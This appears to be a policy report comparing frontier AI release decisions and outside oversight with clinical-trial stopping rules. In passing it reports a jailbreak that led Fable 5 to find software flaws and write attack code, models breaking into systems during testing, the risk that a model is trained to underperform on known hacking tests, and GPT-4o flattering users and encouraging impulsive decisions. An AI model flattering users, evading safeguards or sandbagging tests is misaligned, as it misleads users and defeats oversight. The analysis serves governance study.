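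An exercise with human experts produced the most worrying result. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three plant disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

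Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but there were only three teams of each kind. General teams would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and they could also do so by luck even if specialists kept a modest advantage. No team worked without the model for comparison, so the 72.5 days are the graders' guess.

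Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans containing flaws it had already noticed. In another exercise, five teams used it to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests.

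These are good reasons, but they are not a pre-specified criterion, because Anthropic had not set out which combination of results would count as crossing the threshold. A drug company that sorts Phase II results into go, consider and stop at least defines the "consider" range beforehand. Mythos 5's results fell in a middle range that Anthropic had not defined in advance, so the outcome depended on how it weighed the evidence.

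The release decision did not follow the threshold either. Anthropic added new biology classifiers to Fable 5, the public version, even though it had judged that the model did not reach the threshold. It rated the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions about safeguards happen in this grey area, and proposes adding warning levels below the existing thresholds. That would make the criteria more useful, because a developer could then say in advance what should happen when a model comes close to a threshold.

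Anthropic can also change the safeguard after release. Constantin's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. At launch Anthropic had said it was blocking widely to release the model sooner, and would make the classifiers more precise later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that precision is hard because research on toxins can lead to medicines, as snake venom research led to the blood-pressure drug captopril, and people planning harm can disguise their requests as such research. The change was foreseeable from the launch statement, but Anthropic decided for itself how far to go.

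Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for its public version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the verdict but criticises how Anthropic reached it. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and the reviewers estimate that people taking the RNA test had two to ten times the resources the model had. That could make the model look weaker than it is. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its evidence on chemical and biological risks.

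### A threshold reworded two weeks before a launch

Anthropic changed the wording of this threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the old wording.

| | February 2026 | After the May change |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | It can "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | It can stand in for the scarce experts who are the main barrier |
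| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

The new threshold requires more help from the model but a less severe catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds very close to the help the old threshold required. But the old threshold also required a worse catastrophe, so it is not certain that Mythos 5 would have crossed it.

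Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for it. "Significantly help" is vague, and a good library would meet that standard, whereas an exercise can at least try to measure whether a model replaces a rare expert. Staff are also most likely to notice that a definition is vague while they are applying it to a difficult model. But the same dates would also fit a company that expected an awkward result and changed the definition to avoid it, and the dates alone do not show which explanation is right.

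When criteria change, trial regulators ask who had seen the results rather than guess at motives. That is why FDA refused a sensible change of endpoint in the stroke trial it discussed in 2001. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos 5 before launch, so they knew something about what it could do. Under FDA's approach, the new wording would have applied only from the next model. A milder remedy would be to publish a verdict under both the old and new wordings.

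### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

The May change was one of several. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a date and usually a marked-up comparison, much as a trial registry keeps old entries. Anyone can therefore follow the changes:

| Version | Change to the criteria | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced pre-specified tests with an argument that the model is safely below the threshold | Good tests change too quickly |
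| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next level of safeguards in advance | Abilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required security against sophisticated insiders at the level then coming into use | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do | One company cannot make the industry safe |
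| 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new weapons | Closer match to the danger |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automating AI research | Earlier wording left cases unclear |

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

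Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It may also pause in other cases.

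In place of the old promise, Anthropic sets public goals with dates. In February 2026 it set a goal to become better, by 1 January 2027, at finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) than all the outsiders who compete for its rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with contests held between April and September. The target was fixed in advance, but it measured progress on a project, and a release could have gone ahead even if the company had missed it.

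### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Karnofsky, who worked on version 3.0, defended it in a post on the day it came out. He wrote that he had never expected such policies to lead to a voluntary pause. He had wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought the old policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. He credited it with getting Anthropic to make its models much more resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, because it gave many busy departments a common target.

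Staff understood the next level of safeguards to mean protecting models from government-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought a model might well reach the thresholds that would require this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build it in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equivalent. A company facing such a pause has a strong reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold, and Karnofsky believed the policy was already harming Anthropic's assessment of risk.

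Karnofsky also doubted that there was a clear threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk from novices making weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that a company pausing alone on such inconclusive evidence would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

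Critics answered that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of this. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, and that METR's original proposal had suggested an exception for developers whose rivals rushed ahead. Some critics thought the policy had never been a real commitment, because the company could rewrite it whenever its leaders decided a pause was unwise. Others worried that if no company promised to prove its models safe, regulators would come to see that as normal. They also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stand to make a lot of money by continuing development, as does Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president.

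Karnofsky's strongest point is about incentives, and drug companies know the problem well. Pfizer, for example, had a great deal to lose if the torcetrapib results were bad. In a clinical trial, the company still faces a penalty for bad results, but somebody else sees the results first. Anthropic has mostly done the reverse by removing the penalty and continuing to judge the results itself. Its rules on outside review are a step towards the clinical trial approach, but that review happens after the decision.

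### A threshold reached on a forecast

Crossing Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research now triggers little. In February 2026 the threshold was the point at which a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant progress in what AI can do, rather than in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was speeding up research while overall progress stayed level or slowed. Anthropic wanted to capture the point at which AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing, and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

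Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced what happened next through Anthropic's investor filings. On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had concluded, though with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling of progress that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

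Acting on a forecast is reasonable, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already over. Monitoring committees also act on forecasts when they stop trials for futility, but they calculate conditional power with a known formula. Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private, according to Zinner, and the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration to expect.

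The exact wording of a threshold matters a great deal when a result is this close to it. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the full report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

Under the policy, once this threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research, and examine its models for dangerous tendencies. None of these plans requires the company to stop training or releasing models. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

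### OpenAI's rule about rivals

Under OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, staff graded each model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

The April 2025 version kept only the top two levels. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and chose to handle it through its other rules. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra because it could not rule out the critical level, which shows that the newer version can still constrain OpenAI's decisions.

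The same version introduced the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Similarly, drug regulators may accept a risk in a new drug that they would reject if patients had a better treatment. The sponsor usually has to provide data comparing the new drug with existing treatment, often by giving the older drug to one arm of the trial. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's model from outside, soon after its release, and with a commercial reason to conclude that the clause applies. Because OpenAI has promised to announce any change, outsiders would at least know that it had used the clause.

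### Late tests and changed tasks

No large trial follows its protocol perfectly. Sponsors record the departures, called protocol deviations, and report the important ones to the regulator, whose inspectors can look for others. The lapses that Anthropic published in October 2024, after its policy's first year, are the nearest equivalent. Anthropic listed four:

| Lapse | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
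| A round of tests finished three days late | Extended the interval between rounds from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing a model's ability to work alone | Rewrote the policy, which was unclear about whether this needed a formal change |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Began to track such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin | Noted in the policy that current methods cannot measure the margin reliably |

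Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these cases, and a three-day delay hardly matters. Changing the tasks is more like switching a trial's endpoint. Anthropic believes the new tasks were a stronger test, and that may be right, but the people who replaced the tasks also ran the tests and judged the results. In three of the four cases, the company responded by changing the rule, which can be sensible when a rule is bad. But it also means that a developer can break a rule and then rewrite it without anyone else's consent, whereas Pfizer and BioNTech needed the FDA's agreement to drop an interim analysis.

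*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biology classifiers did not cover contractor traffic for 11 months, a lapse that came to light in August 2026. Contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report, as its current policy requires. But the threshold, the test and the safeguard all existed on paper during those months, while the safeguard was not running.

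### GPT-4o: good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a developer weighing conflicting signals. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In a detailed account published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

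OpenAI's standard tests before the release, including those of the model's behaviour, looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the old or new version and compares their responses. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery.

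OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the public reaction had led it to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a proper randomised comparison, but its endpoint was whether users liked the model. People often enjoy flattery, so this endpoint tends to favour flattering models. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. In effect, the company trained the model on one measure of approval and tested it on another. The torcetrapib trial showed a similar problem, because the drug improved patients' cholesterol but more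 patients died on it than without it.

Fixed criteria based on OpenAI's existing measurements would not have prevented this release, because those measurements were favourable. OpenAI also needed a rule about what to do when experienced testers object. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can only judge them qualitatively and the A/B tests look good. That gives testers' doubts more weight, but the company still decides which doubts are serious enough to block a release.

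### Rollback rules in software

Software companies already use fixed rules to stop a release while it is under way. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one. They decide beforehand how many errors, crashes or slow responses they will accept. If the new version exceeds those limits, an automatic system can send everyone back to the old one without waiting for a manager. Kayenta, a free tool for such comparisons that Google and Netflix released in 2018, scores the new version on a list of measurements and fails it if the score is below a preset mark.

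These rules closely resemble stopping boundaries, and engineers who watch a comparison continuously need the same kind of correction for checking the results repeatedly. But companies mostly apply the rules to product metrics, such as crashes, speed and sales. Software can measure these within minutes, and they are common enough for a small test to detect a change.

Serious misuse is rare and may stay hidden for months. Suppose a new model handles a million conversations and none leads to serious harm. The true rate could still be about three in a million, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 harmful ones daily. The developer might never learn of most of them, so a rollback rule based on the number of known cases might not be triggered.

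A rollback rule could still help with problems that show up quickly in ordinary use. OpenAI could have measured how often the new GPT-4o agreed with false statements and set a limit that, if exceeded, would automatically restore the old version. Withdrawing a model stops its flattery at once, but it cannot take back weapon instructions that somebody has already copied.

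## Who outside the company can block or delay an AI release?

The US government can block an AI release and did so in June 2026, but no US law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission has had a written power to restrict or recall models since August. Auditors, state governments and public testing institutes can examine a model or its paperwork, and some can fine the developer, but none can stop a launch.

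### The executive order of 2 June

Until 2026 the US government tested new models only by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to soundtech2's *Major AI players agree to give US government early AI model access* (2026), a blog post based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

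On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are above the threshold. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, let the government test it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

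The government gets access for up to 30 days before the limited release to those partners, so a developer that offered one week would still be within the framework. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). FDA's 30-day review before a first trial can end in a clinical hold, but the framework gives the government no equivalent power over a model release. The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

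The threshold covers only cybersecurity, so a model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would fall below it. Yet biology was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted Fable 5.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter putting both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

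Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique at issue was asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model resistant to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases. It did not object to government vetoes as such, but wanted them to come from a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical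 facts".

The government has only partly explained its decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee in July and would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that such assessments were CAISI's job and that no other department had to approve a letter of this kind. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also held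 that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

After the suspension, Anthropic tested the technique on eight other models and reports that all of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. The company had a strong interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for Amazon or CAISI to refute if it is wrong. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the directive and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department blocked a model whose protections its own testers rated highly. The department may have had intelligence about foreign users that it could not share, but outsiders cannot judge its decision because it has not published its evaluation.

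The department began to ease the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said appropriate safeguards were in place and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' source. Lutnick did not say which change had satisfied the department, and he reserved the right to alter the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed until 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

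By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

### Did a published criterion exist beforehand?

Anthropic had no published criteria for what would lead the government to block a model. The Commerce Department's letter cited two of its published powers. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Neither specifies how good at hacking a model must be, or how serious a jailbreak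 must be, before the department will act.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The US export control list might have had an entry for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule behind that entry.

Existing guidance suggested otherwise. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website. Under those opinions, using software over the internet did not count as an export as long as the user received no underlying technology or code. A company that had read all the published guidance could reasonably have concluded that export controls did not apply to its chatbot.

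The order of 2 June called for a threshold but gave the agencies until 1 August to set one. The directive came ten days after the order.

The need for speed only partly excuses this. The FDA can impose a clinical hold by telephone on incomplete evidence, which is reasonable when a drug might be killing people. But its regulations list the grounds for a hold in advance, and it must send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days, so the sponsor knows what it must fix. Anthropic had to work out from conversations what would end the block.

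Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which may be a partial remedy. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would not set the score at which a government should step in. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical limits that concern it as a new entry on the control list, which would give every developer the same warning.

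### Approval by request

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and would first give the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reports. OpenAI said that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the delay.

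On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations could have early access to the strongest models, under a programme called Gold Eagle (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that Anthropic's list of partners for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak now needed government approval. Quartz (2026) describes a central body with authority over which partners get each new model. The White House called participation voluntary.

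Both descriptions could be accurate. The June order lets developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners, and a company can decline. But it would be declining a month after the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product. Asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

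Drug sponsors also have reason to follow FDA's advice on a trial design, because the agency will later judge the drug. But that judgment follows a law and extensive published guidance, and the sponsor can appeal. An AI developer that rejected the White House's advice about a partner would have no comparable way to predict the consequences.

### The unpublished testing framework

The agencies completed the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

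Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), made a similar complaint in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) and asked the president to publish the evaluation framework. The White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the August meeting, and the groups argued that secrecy protected the biggest companies. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September.

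There is a case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a known hacking test, and attackers would learn from published tests which abilities worry the NSA most. But the June order classified only the tests, so the White House could publish who decides, how long a review takes and what happens to a model above the threshold without revealing the test questions.

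The secrecy also reverses the arrangement in a clinical trial, where the endpoint is public and the sponsor stays blind to the results. Under the testing framework, the companies know their own test results and know more about the criteria than the public does.

### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over advanced models:

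- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord also asks companies to keep their models from breaking into computer systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents during testing. It creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

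The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which still called the accord nonbinding.

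A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The company also chooses the auditor. By September, Anthropic had picked the consulting firm Accenture for outside safety evaluations (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*).

Such an auditor might have caught the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers within weeks by routinely checking whether each safeguard was running where the company said it was. But the accord does not ask the auditor whether a model should be released, whereas a data monitoring committee advises on whether a trial should continue. The auditor could therefore report that every control was in order even if the company had just released a model it should have held back.

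The auditor reports to the board committee, which would have to impose any delay. OpenAI already has such a committee, but the accord does not require it or the full board to approve a model before release.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models that only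 their staff use.

SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework enforceable, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from rewording its weapons threshold two weeks before a launch. The fine is also small. Even the smallest companies subject to these duties, with about $500 million in annual revenue, take in more than $1 million a day.

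New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much like FDA's ground for stopping a dangerous trial. Lawmakers dropped the ban when they rewrote the act to follow California's law.

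Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They will be compulsory, unlike those in the White House accord, but too infrequent to affect most releases. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after twelve weeks, and at that pace an annual audit could cover four or five models, most of them already on sale.

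Congress could also override the states. In June, House members circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with sections on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. According to ML Strategies, a lobbying firm, it combines third-party audits with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development. If Congress passed it in that form, developers would follow one national set of rules instead of three, but the Illinois audits might never happen.

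### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any US state's law. It sets special duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers must follow the law either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

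That chapter requires something close to a go/no-go criterion. A developer must define risk levels in advance, mainly by what the model can do, and explain which it would accept. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. It must send a report on all this to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version.

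The developer picks its own release criteria and does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. Where necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher.

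The European Commission's authority over AI releases is the outside power most like a clinical hold, because it rests on published law and the developer knows beforehand who can use it. It differs from a hold in timing, because the Commission may get the full report on a model three weeks after millions of people have started using it. A recall would also apply only in Europe, and it could not retrieve model weights that the developer had made public.

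### Government testing institutes

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models themselves, while state regulators see only documents and reports. This makes the two institutes the nearest public equivalent to the people who analyse a trial's data. Developers give them access by agreement, often before release. Microsoft signed agreements with both on the same day this spring, and the British one is broader, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

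Neither institute can block a release. The developer decides when the institutes get a model, which version, and how long they have to test it. An institute that warned of a serious danger could embarrass a developer that released the model anyway, but it depends on that developer for access to the next model. Neither institute has a duty to publish its findings.

CAISI has one advantage over its British counterpart because it belongs to the department that enforces export controls. If its testers found a serious problem, the Commerce Department could act within a day, as it did on 12 June. But this may also make developers more careful about what they show CAISI. In a clinical trial, the monitoring committee is separate from FDA partly so that it can see all the data during the trial without each result becoming a regulatory matter.

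The institutes, private testers and Anthropic's staff also tested Fable 5 before its launch, for thousands of hours in total. The finding that led to the block came from researchers at Amazon no later than three days after the launch. Outside testing before a release will miss some problems, just as a trial of 3,000 people can miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000. The power to withdraw a product therefore matters as well as the power to delay it.

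### The checks side by side

The table puts each outside check, and a trial's DMC, to the three questions that apply to both drug trials and AI releases.

| Check | Were the criteria fixed before anyone saw the data? | What does the outsider see? | Can the outsider stop the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC in a drug trial | Yes, in the protocol and charter, though members may use judgment | Results by treatment arm, before the sponsor | No, it advises the sponsor; FDA or an ethics board can act on its advice |
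| US export controls, June 2026 | No published criterion | Amazon's report and the government's own assessment, which is unpublished | Yes; the directive led Anthropic to shut off two models |
| Gold Eagle, as CNBC reported it | None published | The developer's list of proposed partners | Reportedly yes, for early access; the White House calls it voluntary |
| US testing framework | A threshold for hacking ability, which is secret | The model, for up to 30 days before limited release | Not under the framework, but export controls remain available |
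| Auditor under the White House accord | Companies are to set their own minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the company's controls work | No, it reports to a committee of the board |
| California and New York laws | The developer's own framework, which it can change | Published reports, and incidents after they happen | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois law | The developer's own framework | An independent audit once a year from 2028 | No |
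| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but the developer chooses them | A report on the model; the Commission can also test it | Not before release; the Commission can restrict or recall a model afterwards |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The institutes choose their tests, with no published pass mark | The model, if the developer agrees | No |

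## Could a monitoring committee and stopping rules work for AI releases?

Stopping rules could work for harms that are fairly common and appear soon after a release, because a developer can count them and withdraw the model within hours. They would do little against a rare catastrophe such as a biological attack, and developers have to test for that risk before release. An outside committee could help with both kinds of harm if it saw the evidence before the company acted on it. The four main objections to borrowing these methods from drug trials each limit how far the idea applies, but none rules it out.

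### Most releases have no control group

A data monitoring committee (DMC) can tell whether a drug is harming patients because it compares patients who receive the drug with a control group. A developer that gives a new model to everyone at once has no control group. If reports of bad medical advice rise the following week, the new model may be worse, or more people may be asking about their health.

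Developers can avoid this problem, because they rarely have to release a model to everyone on the same day. OpenAI gave the flattering version of GPT-4o to a randomly chosen share of users before the full release. A developer could likewise give a new model to a random 1% of its users, keep a similar group on the old one, and let a committee compare the two groups. The old model would serve as the control, as standard treatment does in many drug trials.

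Hospitals need other trial designs, and *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) describes several. A cluster trial randomly assigns whole hospitals rather than single patients, which makes sense when colleagues share a tool. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the tool, usually in random order. This design suits AI releases well because developers already widen access in steps, so they would only have to choose at random which companies or countries go first.

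Cluster trials need more people because users in the same company tend to have similar experiences. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users in each company and ρ measures how similar their experiences are. With 1,000 users per company and a ρ of 0.001, the trial needs about twice as many users.

A developer can make the comparison before release for the most dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, with and without the model. These trials measure whether people succeed at a task, so developers do not have to wait for rare events. Detecting even a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%, with 80% power, takes about 60 people in each group, far more than the seven chemists and three controls in Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.

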